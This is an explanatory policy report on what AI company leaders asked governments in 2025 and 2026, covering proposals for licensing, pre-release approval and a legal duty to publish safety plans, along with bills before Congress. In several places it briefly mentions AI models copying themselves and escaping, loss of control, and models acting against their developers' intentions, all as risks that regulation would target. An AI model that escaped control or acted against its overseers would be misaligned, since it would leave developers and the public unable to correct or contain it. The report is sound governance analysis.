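# What AI company chief executives asked of governments in 2025: proposals for oversight and international cooperation, and how they were received

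## What AI company leaders asked of governments in 2025, and the setting

In 2025, the heads of the companies that build the most capable AI systems often told governments publicly what they wanted done about those systems. They testified before the US Congress, answered a White House consultation, gave television interviews and wrote newspaper articles. Some asked for binding rules on their own companies, while others asked mainly for relief from rules, above all the growing number of US state AI laws.

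Most of these requests concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, which legislators usually define by the computing power used to train them. A company that trains such models is a frontier developer. By the start of 2025, the larger developers were already publishing some safety documents, though no law required it. A safety framework is a developer's written plan for assessing and reducing severe risks from its models. A system card accompanies the release of a particular model and summarises its safeguards, the tests it went through and their results.

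Much of the discussion concerned models that did not exist yet. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, though companies define it differently, and superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. In its March submission to the White House, Anthropic (2025) preferred the term "powerful AI", meaning a system that performs at or above the level of a Nobel Prize winner in most disciplines and can use every digital interface an office worker uses, work alone on a task for hours, days or weeks, and control laboratory equipment and robots. The company thought such systems could arrive as early as late 2026, which largely explains the urgency of its requests.

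### The speakers

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, was the steadiest advocate of binding rules among the leading chief executives in 2025. He oversaw research at OpenAI until he and six colleagues, including his sister Daniela, left to start Anthropic in 2021. They wanted a different approach to developing safer AI, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*. Sam Altman, who co-founded and runs OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had asked for a stricter regime than Amodei's in 2023 but wanted much less by 2025. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, spoke mostly about international bodies and standards, while Google itself handled the requests to Washington.

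Other company leaders are less central to this report. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, rather than its chief executive, set out the company's policy requests, and early in the year he concentrated on chip export rules. Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, had called for a pause in advanced AI development in 2023 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025) and had since become a close adviser to President Trump. Mark Zuckerberg's Meta did not publicise its proposals to the White House when its rivals publicised theirs, and in July it refused to sign the European Union's code of practice for AI models. That month Arthur Mensch, who runs the French developer Mistral, joined other European business leaders in asking the EU to postpone key parts of its AI Act by two years.

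### The starting point, and what changed

On 16 May 2023 Altman told a Senate subcommittee that he wanted the government to license powerful models. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023) records Senator John Kennedy asking each witness for two or three rules they would impose if they were "queen or king for a day". Altman said he would form an agency "that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. He would also require independent audits and set tests that a model must pass before release, for example on whether it can replicate itself and escape into the wild. Licensing is a form of prior approval, which means that a developer may not release a model until a government body permits it. According to the law firm Pillsbury, senators of both parties supported a federal AI agency, including Richard Durbin, Lindsey Graham, Peter Welch and Cory Booker.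 DW's *ChatGPT chief urges AI regulation in US Senate testimony* quoted Altman as saying that the US should go first but that "we do need something global".

Congress did not create the agency, but an executive order that President Biden issued in October 2023 covered part of what it would have done. Donald Trump revoked the order within hours of his inauguration on 20 January 2025. It had required developers of AI systems that posed risks to national security, the economy, or public health or safety to share their safety test results with the government before release (Shepardson, 2025, *Trump revokes Biden executive order on addressing AI risks*). The requirement rested on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, and applied only to systems above a set threshold. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had publicly committed to welcoming third-party oversight before the order,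 and they remained free to keep those commitments after the legal duty ended.

The order had also led the Commerce Department to create the US AI Safety Institute, according to Bloomberg Government's *Biden's Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* (2025). The institute continued after Trump revoked the order, and in June 2025 the department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

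Also on 20 January, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model it described as performing on par with OpenAI's o1 (DeepSeek, 2025). Anyone could download R1, and its licence allowed modification and commercial use. A week later, shares in Nvidia, the chipmaker that supplies most of the AI industry, fell almost 17% in a day, cutting the company's market value by nearly $600 billion (Kahn, 2025, *DeepSeek caused a $600 billion freakout*). Trump called the release a "wake-up call" for American industry, but he also thought a cheaper way of building AI could be a good thing (Nolan, 2025).

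OpenAI and Anthropic both cited R1 in their submissions to the White House, but drew different lessons from it. OpenAI (2025) treated the model as a sign that the American lead "is not wide and is narrowing", and argued that state AI laws helped China because states could enforce them more easily against American firms than Chinese ones. Anthropic had tested R1 and found that it answered most questions about making biological weapons, even when the questioner's malice was obvious. It conceded that R1's own capabilities did not threaten national security, but concluded that the government needed to be able to test any powerful model quickly, wherever it came from. Each company used competition with China as a new argument for a policy that suited its existing outlook.

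The administration's preference was clear by February, when Vice President J.D. Vance cautioned against "excessive regulation" at an international AI summit in Paris, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI lays out key proposals for Trump admin AI Action Plan*. Altman's language had shifted in the same direction. At a Senate hearing in May, he asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", and Fortune (2025) called this testimony "worlds away" from his 2023 appearance.

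### The White House consultation

Three days after revoking Biden's order, Trump signed *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). It gave officials 180 days to write an action plan that would "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". It also required them to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and suspend, revise or rescind anything that hindered this goal. On 6 February, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the public for ideas for the plan, and it accepted them until 15 March.

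NITRD, the federal research-coordination office that collected the submissions, gives a final count of 10,068, excluding duplicates and submissions that did not address the question. TechTarget's *Google, OpenAI target state laws in AI action plan* gave an early figure of more than 8,700. The White House (2025) published the comments in April. The respondents included companies, think tanks, publishers, civil liberties groups and trade associations. Just Security compared a selection of the submissions by theme and found concern about China's progress in nearly every one.

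OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all wanted faster permits for the power lines that new data centres need. *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation* (Meyer, 2025), a comparison written two days after the deadline, showed that they disagreed about oversight. OpenAI wanted a voluntary partnership with the federal government together with preemption, meaning that federal law would override state law. Google also wanted preemption, but it could accept federal regulation that dealt with particular uses of AI and did not hold developers responsible for other people's misuse. Anthropic asked the government to keep the AI Safety Institute and build up its ability to test models.

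They also disagreed over export controls, the government limits on selling advanced chips, chipmaking tools or model files abroad. Anthropic wanted tighter limits on chips. OpenAI and Microsoft wanted more countries to be able to buy American chips freely, and Google objected to the existing rule as a whole.

The AI Action Plan, released in July 2025, was not binding by itself. Trump issued three executive orders alongside it that were binding on federal agencies, as IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, pointed out. The orders covered "woke AI" in government, permits for data centres and exports of American AI technology. Anthropic welcomed the plan and said that many of its recommendations matched what the company had asked for in March. The company still wanted strict export controls and a transparency standard, which would legally require developers to publish how they manage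 serious risks and what their tests found, without the state setting the safety level.

### Why a chief executive would ask for oversight

In an interview with Anderson Cooper broadcast on CBS's *60 Minutes* in November 2025, Amodei said he was "deeply uncomfortable with these decisions being made by a few companies", and gave this as one reason he had always argued for regulation. When Cooper asked who had elected him and Altman, Amodei replied, "No one. Honestly, no one" (Rogelberg, 2026, *'I'm deeply uncomfortable'*). He returned to the point in a podcast interview in February 2026, telling the Indian investor Nikhil Kamath that power over AI had become concentrated "almost overnight, almost by accident" (Fortune, 2026).

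This is an argument about legitimacy. Decisions about how much testing a model needs, or how much risk is acceptable, affect people who have no say in them, and Congress had passed no law requiring developers to test for safety. The argument would hold even if every chief executive were wise and careful. Altman's case in 2023 was instead about danger. He argued that models were growing more powerful and that government intervention would be "critical" to reducing the risks.

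AI companies also have a commercial reason to want regulation. A company that spends time and money on safety is at a disadvantage if its rivals do not, and a rule that binds all of them reduces that disadvantage. Amodei said on another podcast in February 2026 that Anthropic was under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure" and that its safety work made this harder. Critics are more suspicious of this incentive. After Anthropic reported that hackers had used Claude in a largely automated cyberattack, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a worried senator that he was "being played by people who want regulatory capture". Regulatory capture occurs when a regulated firm shapes rules to serve itself, for example by burdening its rivals.

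Taken literally, though, Amodei's remark supports more than Anthropic was asking for. If the problem is that a few companies make the decisions, a duty to publish does not fully solve it, because those companies would still decide and the public would only know more about how. Requiring prior approval would give the decision to regulators. Someone could still prefer publication because they think regulators do not yet know enough to decide well, but that argument depends on what governments are competent to do, and discomfort about unelected executives is not enough to settle it.

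### Whose words, and in what setting

To understand what "OpenAI" or "Anthropic" asked for, a reader needs to know who was speaking. A chief executive's own words, in testimony, an interview or a signed article, show what that person was willing to defend in public. In a June 2025 article in *The New York Times*, for example, Amodei opposed the moratorium, a proposal in Congress to bar US states from enforcing AI laws for ten years, arguing that AI was advancing "too head-spinningly fast" for so long a ban. Spoken remarks are often vivid but short on detail, and interviewers seldom ask about specifics such as the size of a fine.

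Company filings have far more detail and usually come from policy staff. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, signed its March submission, which mentions Altman only when citing an essay he wrote. It is reasonable to hold OpenAI to the submission, but not to quote it as Altman's personal opinion. Filings are also written for a particular reader. OpenAI opened with a quotation from Trump's January order, Anthropic began by supporting the effort to strengthen "America's dominance", and Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) quoted the order's language about dominance in its second paragraph. That language is not good evidence of what the companies would have asked of a different president.

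Lobbying is the hardest to see. O'Brien (2023) reported in *Sam Altman pleads with Congress to regulate 'increasingly powerful' A.I. systems* that Altman dined with dozens of members of Congress on the eve of his 2023 testimony, and that several came away impressed. Unlike the hearing, the dinner has no public transcript. American companies must disclose each quarter what they spend on federal lobbying and which bills they discussed, but they need not say which side they took. Political donations are sometimes more revealing. In February 2026 Anthropic said it had given $20 million to Public First Action, a group that favours AI regulation and that opposed political committees backed by investors in OpenAI.

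These kinds of evidence can conflict for a single company in a single year. When they do, the filing and the money probably deserve more weight than the interview, because the company has to live with the consequences if it gets what it asked for.

### Four questions to ask of a proposal

"Thoughtful regulation" could mean almost anything. A proposal becomes concrete once it specifies who has a duty, what triggers it, who checks compliance, and what happens if they breach it.

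Altman's 2023 licensing proposal was fairly complete. It would have applied to any developer working above some level of capability. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that he was thinking of the approach to AGI, not the models of the day, but he gave no number, and capability is harder to measure than computing power. It was also slightly unclear when the rules would apply. In his opening statement he spoke of licences for "development and release", which would cover a model still in training, whereas the tests he described to Kennedy applied before release. A new agency would do the checking, and outside experts would audit compliance. A developer that broke the rules would lose its licence and, presumably, the right to continue the work.

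OpenAI's submission of March 2025 proposed that American AI companies cooperate with the government on a "purely voluntary and optional basis". The scheme would impose no duties or penalties on them. The Commerce Department would oversee it, and the government could compare American AI with that of rival countries and examine foreign models for back doors or malign influence. Companies that joined would receive benefits, including easier access to government contracts and protection from some state laws.

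Anthropic's submission of the same month falls somewhere in between. It said that if evidence showed AI systems to pose critical national security risks, then developers "like Anthropic" should have to test for those risks. That sentence proposes a real duty, but the duty is conditional and carries no stated penalty. Someone would still have to decide when the evidence was strong enough, and Anthropic wanted the government to first build the capacity to make that judgement.

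### Main statements of 2025

| Date | Who | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| January | Dario Amodei | Argues in an essay that DeepSeek's progress makes export controls on chips more important |
| February | Demis Hassabis | Proposes international bodies for AGI modelled on the physics laboratory CERN and the International Atomic Energy Agency |
| 11 February | Dario Amodei | Calls the Paris AI summit a missed opportunity |
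| 6 March | Anthropic | Asks the White House for government testing of powerful models and tighter chip export controls |
| 13 March | OpenAI | Asks the White House for a voluntary federal partnership and preemption of state laws |
| 13 March | Google | Asks the White House for preemption and a national framework for frontier models |
| 8 May | Sam Altman | Tells a Senate committee he wants "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down" |
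| 5 June | Dario Amodei | Opposes the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in *The New York Times* |
| 3 July | Arthur Mensch and other European business leaders | Ask the EU to postpone key parts of the AI Act by two years |
| 7 July | Anthropic | Proposes a transparency standard for frontier developers |
| 18 July | Meta | Announces that it will not sign the EU code of practice |
| July | Anthropic | Welcomes the AI Action Plan and repeats its request for export controls and a transparency standard |
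| 8 September | Anthropic | Endorses California's frontier AI transparency bill, SB 53 |
| 6 November | OpenAI | Recommends shared safety standards among frontier developers |
| 16 November | Dario Amodei | Says on *60 Minutes* that he is "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies making the decisions about AI |

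## Government approval before a model is released

Altman asked a Senate committee for licensing in 2023, but in May 2025 he told another that requiring government approval before AI models are released would be "disastrous". Anthropic did not ask for such approval in 2025 either. But by December 2026, Amodei wanted the government to be able to block dangerous models, and members of Congress had proposed three bills that would give it that power.

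### How prior approval works

A prior approval law starts with a threshold, so that it covers only a few frontier developers. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026, set its threshold at 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan. Anthropic (2026) proposed 10²⁵, but only for companies that also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Operations are easy to count, but they measure danger only indirectly. Anthropic acknowledges that dangerous models may come to need less computing power, and that a threshold based on capabilities may then make more sense.

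A developer above the threshold gives a regulator the results of its own tests, a description of its safeguards and its case that the remaining risk is acceptable. Someone else, such as a government laboratory or a private evaluator that the government recognises, then tests the model. The regulator allows the release, perhaps with conditions, or refuses it. It also needs the power to withdraw approval later if the model proves more dangerous than the tests suggested. That power works well for a model that runs on its developer's own servers. But nobody can recall a model like DeepSeek's R1, whose files anyone could download, so the regulator's only effective decision on such models is the one it makes before release.

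The effect of government review depends heavily on what happens if the regulator does nothing. Under prior approval, the model stays unreleased, so the developer has to wait for a slow regulator. If the regulator can only block releases, the developer can go ahead unless it is stopped in time. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, criticised a framework centred on a mandatory pre-release test by CAISI. Under that framework, CAISI could not block a model, and a developer could release its model anyway if CAISI missed the deadline. The test would therefore bind developers only if CAISI had enough staff and tools to keep up with every release.

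Emergency powers are an even weaker check on release. A bill from Representative Ted Lieu would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). Such an order could limit the damage from a model already in use, but it would come only after something had gone wrong.

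Governments can license the developer, approve each model, or do both. Aviation regulators do both. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), for example, certifies each aircraft design and separately certifies the airlines that fly the aircraft. A company licence lets the regulator examine things that no single release reveals, such as security, staffing and models used only internally. But revoking a licence is drastic. ChatGPT had more than 500 million weekly users by May 2025, and a regulator might well hesitate to cut them all off because of a fault in one new model.

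Approving each model avoids that problem, but developers change their models constantly, so the law has to define which changes need a new decision. Anthropic faced the same question when it proposed rules for system cards. It would require a new card when a model is materially more capable in a dangerous area than anything its developer has deployed before, or when a comparable model has materially weaker safeguards. A law on approval could use the same test, though companies and regulators would probably argue about what "materially" means.

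### The Senate hearing of 8 May 2025

Four executives testified at the Senate Commerce Committee's hearing, "Winning the AI Race": Altman, Brad Smith of Microsoft, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD and Michael Intrator of CoreWeave, which runs data centres for AI. Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman, said in his opening remarks that the country could choose between "entrepreneurial freedom" and the "command and control policies of Europe", according to the transcript published by Lima-Strong (2025).

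Cruz later asked Altman about a European-style system of prior approval. Altman called it "disastrous", and Smith agreed. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the largest general-purpose models to test and document them, but not to get official permission before release, so the system Altman rejected was closer to his own 2023 proposal than to European law.

Lima-Strong summarized Altman as objecting to rules that would make developers "vet their systems before rolling them out", which is broader than Cruz's question. Altman objected to needing the government's permission. OpenAI was already vetting its models. In his written statement for the hearing, *Testimony of Sam Altman* (2025), he told the senators that "we red-team relentlessly", meaning that OpenAI attacks its own models to find their weaknesses.

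Altman accepted some rules. "Of course there will be rules," he told Senator Tim Sheehy, adding that there needed to be "some guardrails". He also accepted a risk-based approach, in which stricter rules apply to greater dangers, and standards that industry writes and government then makes official. When Senator Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, asked whether the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) needed to set standards, the other three witnesses said yes. Altman replied, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful." His written testimony contained no regulatory proposal. Much of it concerned infrastructure, which he said the country needed "a lot more" of.

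Opponents of approval argued that it would slow American companies in their competition with China. Smith thought the race would be won by the country whose technology the rest of the world adopted most widely. If he was right, delaying the release of American models could lose customers to a Chinese competitor, and some might never come back. Cruz said the American and European economies were "virtually identical in size" in 1993 and that the American one had since become more than 50% larger. But he credited this growth to shale gas and oil as well as technology, so the comparison is little evidence about the effects of regulation and almost none about the effects of requiring approval for AI models.

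The strength of the China argument depends on how long approval would take. A two-year wait would be a serious setback in an industry that releases new models every few months, but a few weeks of testing might hardly matter. Smith also told the committee that American exports depend on keeping other countries' trust. A credible government test might help maintain that trust, particularly among foreign buyers who cannot test a frontier model themselves.

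Cruz was more hostile to regulation than his witnesses were. He called even government guidance on best practices "seemingly something out of Orwell" and complained that many in the industry had "foolishly" supported such ideas. He planned a bill to create a regulatory sandbox, which would free companies from some existing rules while they tried out AI products. Cantwell pressed for NIST standards as a way to go faster, and compared them to the shared protocols that had helped the internet grow.

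Lima-Strong reported "a notable shift in posture" since 2023. The charge of reversal is fair on pre-release approval, because Altman now rejected a power he had once asked the government to take. The change came before the hearing, though, since OpenAI had told the White House in March that it wanted a voluntary partnership.

### Why Anthropic did not ask for approval in 2025

According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged Congress in 2025 to make developers of powerful models disclose their testing methods and their plans for reducing risk before release. He did not endorse the oversight bill the article covers. Under his proposal, developers would have to make these disclosures to the public but could release a model without anyone's approval.

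Amodei explained the choice in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay. Anthropic could see in 2023 and 2024 that AI might one day help people make biological weapons or behave dangerously on its own, but nobody knew exactly how these risks would appear or how best to test for them. He feared that a law written then would impose "pointless or low-value compliance requirements" and miss the most important dangers. Starting with publication would produce evidence that legislators could later use to write narrow rules for the risks that turned out to be serious.

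This argument has some merit. In 2023, Altman's example of a test was whether a model could copy itself and escape. Three years later, the capability that did most to change Amodei's mind was finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. A statute with a fixed list of tests from 2023 could easily have left that capability out.

Congress can set the general duty and let an agency update the tests, as it does in aviation, instead of writing a fixed list into law. The worry that rules will quickly become outdated is a good reason to give a regulator some discretion. Anthropic's later framework would have an agency review the thresholds at least once a year.

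The immaturity of the tests is also a problem for developers, who have to decide whether to release their models using the same poor tests a regulator would have. Doubt about the results therefore does not by itself favour leaving the decision to the company, which has money at stake. It may favour a modest approval system that refuses release only in clear cases, or it may be a reason to delay requiring approval if the regulator would be likely to block harmless models. Amodei's account does not settle whether blocking harmless models would have been worse in 2025 than releasing harmful ones.

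Amodei's later position suggests that the immaturity of testing was never decisive. When Anthropic asked for a power to block models in June 2026, it still thought "a mature independent evaluation ecosystem does not yet exist". Three months later, the Atlantic Council's *AI is sprinting past human control. Can testing and evaluation catch up?* (2026) also said frontier AI was exposing the limits of existing tests. But the evidence of danger had changed. If developers and legislators wait for that evidence before they start on a law, the law will be late. Amodei concedes this in the essay, where he worries that the first government actions are "at least a year out of step" with AI's progress.

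Another reason he gives seems to me to explain more. He says that measures such as transparency and export controls "have felt like all that was possible". That was a reasonable reading of Congress after a hearing at which the committee's chairman treated voluntary guidance as a threat to freedom. But whether approval was politically possible is a separate question from whether it would have been a good idea.

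### Amodei's proposal of June 2026

By then Anthropic had built Claude Mythos Preview, whose ability to find security flaws, Amodei writes, "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape". He took it as proof that AI models had become tools of national strategic importance, and expected biological risks to follow. His essay compares frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which are essential to a modern economy but can kill many people if they are badly designed. He wants regulation modelled on agencies such as the FAA, with technical tests for every frontier model and government power to block or reverse a release. Hassabis also returned to the subject of oversight in 2026, proposing a watchdog.

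Anthropic published a legislative framework alongside the essay. It covers four risks:

- biological weapons
- offensive cyber operations
- loss of control of AI systems
- automated research and development that could make the other three worse

Developers would test their models for all four and publish summaries of the results. Within six months of the law's enactment, each would also have to bring in at least one independent evaluator. The evaluator would see the company's most capable models and unredacted risk reports, question its staff, and publish a review stating any disagreement with the company's conclusions. To keep companies from choosing lenient evaluators, Anthropic suggests that agencies rate evaluators and perhaps assign the best ones at random.

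Anthropic is more tentative about blocking releases and offers legislators "possible approaches" to choose from. In the main one, an agency could act if a developer had not completed the required reports, if the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest, or lacked enough time or access, or if the developer or evaluator had found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The agency could then seek fines, a ban on deploying further models until the developer fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrictions on models already in use. Optional protections against abuse by the agency include requiring it to go to court for any of these remedies and barring it from acting on its own assessment of the risk.

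An aircraft maker cannot put a new design into passenger service until the FAA certifies it, but Anthropic's framework would not require a developer to wait for a certificate before releasing a model. The evaluator would review the company's latest risk report, which might be up to six months old. A legislator could use elements of the framework to require prior approval, but Anthropic did not explicitly ask for that.

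Amodei's comparison with drugs also brings back the question of delay. Later in the same essay, he complains that a new drug typically spends seven to eight years in the regulatory pipeline, and he wants regulators to speed up. He says he worries more about slow regulation of the things AI will help to invent than about slow regulation of AI itself. His position is coherent, but it leaves open how an AI regulator would avoid the habits he criticises in drug regulators.

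In October 2026 Politico published a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that the bill might make it harder to block a dangerous model than it is under existing law. The Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court, which would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft did not require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

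The draft would also let evaluators certify themselves, without a licence or government standards. A month earlier, more than 100 researchers and others had called for stricter conditions by signing the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They wanted evaluators to have no other significant business with the companies they assess and to accept no payment that depends on their findings.

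There is a serious case for involving a court, because a government that can stop a company's main product can use that power to punish it for something else. Hashim himself describes Anthropic as the target of "a capricious executive branch". But the draft went well beyond protecting developers from political pressure, since a judge with no duty to defer to the government could also overrule a careful and impartial finding of danger. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, responded to the criticism by promising to revise the language on state law, and suggested that future proposals would address some of the other complaints.

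### The bills before Congress

The FRONTIER Act came first. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with four colleagues from both parties (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The bill placed greater duties on larger developers. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the July version as "a visibility bill at heart" that relies on transparency reports, independent audits and incident reporting, but also includes an emergency power.

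Pressure for stronger measures grew over the summer. After an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted the FRONTIER Act to include rules on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Committees had approved eleven AI bills by mid-September, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

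Cantwell's position had also changed. In October she set out six principles for dealing with catastrophic risks and other harms from AI (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*, 2026).

By early December three proposals stood out. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) found that all three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

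| Bill | Who tests the model | What can stop a release | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | The developer needs approval before release | Introduced in the Senate by Adam Schiff on 3 December |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | The government can block a dangerous model, but there are no binding federal safety standards | Put forward by Trahan; Obernolte has not formally joined |
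| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | The model must meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block it | Discussion draft from Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer |

Only the MONITOR Act would create a full licensing system for models. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect write the Trump administration's existing practice into law. In September, Schiff had written in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that independent monitors inside AI companies were among the most promising ideas he had heard.

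Hashim and colleagues nevertheless judge the SAFE AI Act to be the strongest of the three, mainly because it regulates more of what companies do internally. Government evaluators would test a model before the developer used it internally as well as before release. A company could use a powerful model to automate research and build its successor without ever releasing it, so a rule that applied only at release would come too late. The bill would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow and require meaningful human oversight, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. It would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties.

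The outline from Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer is the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) quotes Maloy, a Utah Republican, as saying companies should be able to show "they've done their homework" before their systems go into wide use. Jacobs stressed civil penalties and a targeted emergency power for serious and immediate dangers.

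That emergency power would take effect almost at once, but most of the bill would not apply for 18 months. Slightly more time than that passed between Altman's "disastrous" remark and the introduction of the MONITOR Act, and both the models and the politics changed a great deal in between. A shorter wait would give the government less time to hire evaluators and write standards, which would bring back the problem that the Institute for Security and Technology identified in another form.

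None of the three bills is law, and this Congress has little time left to pass one. Unfinished bills lapse when its term ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce them. Democrats will control both chambers in the next Congress, but they would still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override a veto.

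## A legal duty to publish safety plans and test results

In July 2025 Anthropic asked for much less than any of these bills would require. Its *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* is two pages long and leaves every decision about releasing a model to the company that built it. The company would have to publish its plan for dealing with the worst risks and a summary of its tests, and be truthful about whether it had followed the plan. Amodei had asked for federal disclosure rules in *The New York Times* a month earlier, and the framework gave the details.

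A request this modest suited the Washington of that summer. Axios, reporting the announcement, called transparency "a light-touch way to approach policy".

### What the framework would require

The duties would fall only on companies developing frontier models. Legislators would identify these companies by some combination of computing power, computing cost, performance on tests, revenue and research spending. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), the post that accompanied the framework, gave examples of thresholds the company had discussed internally: annual revenue of about $100 million, or about $1 billion a year in research and development or capital spending. Anthropic asked start-ups to suggest better numbers. A spending threshold could cover a well-funded laboratory that spends billions before it sells anything, but the wording does not make clear whether crossing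 one threshold would be enough.

Before releasing a model, a covered company would need a safety framework, which Anthropic calls a Secure Development Framework. It would have to address two kinds of catastrophic risk: a model helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and a model causing significant harm by acting on its own, against the intentions of its developers and users. The company would describe its standards, tests and mitigations, and explain how it could later change the framework. It would also name a responsible corporate officer, describe how employees can raise concerns without retaliation, and keep every version of the framework for at least five years.

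The company would publish the plan on its website. It could redact trade secrets, confidential business information and anything whose publication would endanger the public or the model's security, but it would have to identify each redaction and briefly justify it. The two-page proposal would not give any government agency a right to see the full version.

The company would publish a system card when it released a new model or added a substantial new capability to an old one. It would also certify publicly that it was complying with the plan, but nobody outside the company would have to confirm this.

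The framework would prohibit companies from making "intentionally false or materially misleading" statements about their compliance. An attorney general could seek civil penalties for material violations, though the company would first have 30 days to correct them. Anthropic did not propose an amount for the penalties.

The ban on false statements is also meant to protect employees who report their employer. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), a study requested by Governor Gavin Newsom, explained the problem three weeks before Anthropic published its proposal. Many whistleblower laws protect people who report violations of the law. A company that releases a model in breach of its own safety policy may create a danger without breaking any law, so an employee who reports it may have no protection. If lying about compliance is illegal, the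 employee has a violation to report, and Anthropic expected existing protections to apply.

### Two invented companies

Suppose Larkfield AI earns $400 million a year, spends $1.5 billion on R&D and trains its own frontier models. Tern Labs earns $12 million and spends $40 million, mostly on adapting other companies' models for hospitals. Under Anthropic's example thresholds, the law would cover Larkfield and exempt Tern. Tern would not have to publish anything, even if it took a powerful model that anyone can download and removed the safeguards. Anthropic justifies the exemption by saying that small developers' models pose little risk of catastrophe, which is usually true but would not be true of Tern's modified model.

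In its plan, Larkfield promises that before each release, outside biologists will spend three weeks trying to get the model to help them make a dangerous pathogen, and that the company will fix any serious problem they find. It names its head of research as the responsible officer. In the version on its website, it blacks out the biologists' questions and adds a note that publishing them could help someone build a weapon.

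Larkfield's next model is ready ten days before a rival's launch. The company gives the biologists four days, they find nothing serious, and it releases the model. The system card describes the biologists' work but not how long it lasted, and Larkfield certifies that it has followed its plan. An engineer who arranged the sessions knows that the certification is false.

The law makes the certificate unlawful, so the engineer can report it to the attorney general with a much better claim to protection than if Larkfield had only broken a promise. The attorney general notifies Larkfield, which then has 30 days to fix the violation. It could give the biologists their full three weeks and publish a correction in that time. Larkfield might then pay nothing if the right to cure covers false statements, but the framework does not specify whether it does. If Larkfield refuses to fix the violation,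 the attorney general can ask for a penalty, though the model can stay on sale throughout the process.

The outcome depends on how Larkfield worded its promise. Had it written that outside experts would test its models "as appropriate", four days of testing might well have met that standard. The certificate would then have been true, and the engineer would have had nothing unlawful to report. Larkfield could also have let the biologists finish, learned that the model was dangerous, published a summary of the finding and still legally released the model, if its plan left that decision to management.

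### Why disclosure might help

Anthropic's argument that publication would give legislators evidence for later rules depends on the fact that developers know more about their models than anyone else does. Bommasani and colleagues give historical examples of companies that withheld such knowledge. ExxonMobil's researchers modelled global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy, while the company publicly called such projections uncertain. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, but they paid for public statements that stressed doubt. Bommasani and colleagues do not accuse AI companies of similar motives, but they cite an index of 14 major developers' openness in 2024, in which the average score was 47% for information about risks and 31% for mitigations.

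Disclosure also costs companies little money. Bommasani and colleagues point out that companies already produce much of this information for their own use. They also expect some competitive benefit, because customers and critics can compare companies' published practices and notice a careless company. American courts, however, are more likely to uphold a disclosure rule if the information is factual and uncontroversial than if it is highly subjective. A test result should usually qualify, but a company's opinion about the chance of a catastrophe might not.

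Anthropic also argued that a law would stop companies from dropping what they already did voluntarily. In December 2025 it wrote that putting these practices into law meant companies could not abandon them "quietly" when competition intensified. Publishing a worrying test result invites criticism, and a company whose rivals publish nothing may be tempted to stop. That temptation should grow as models become more capable, since the results will become more worrying.

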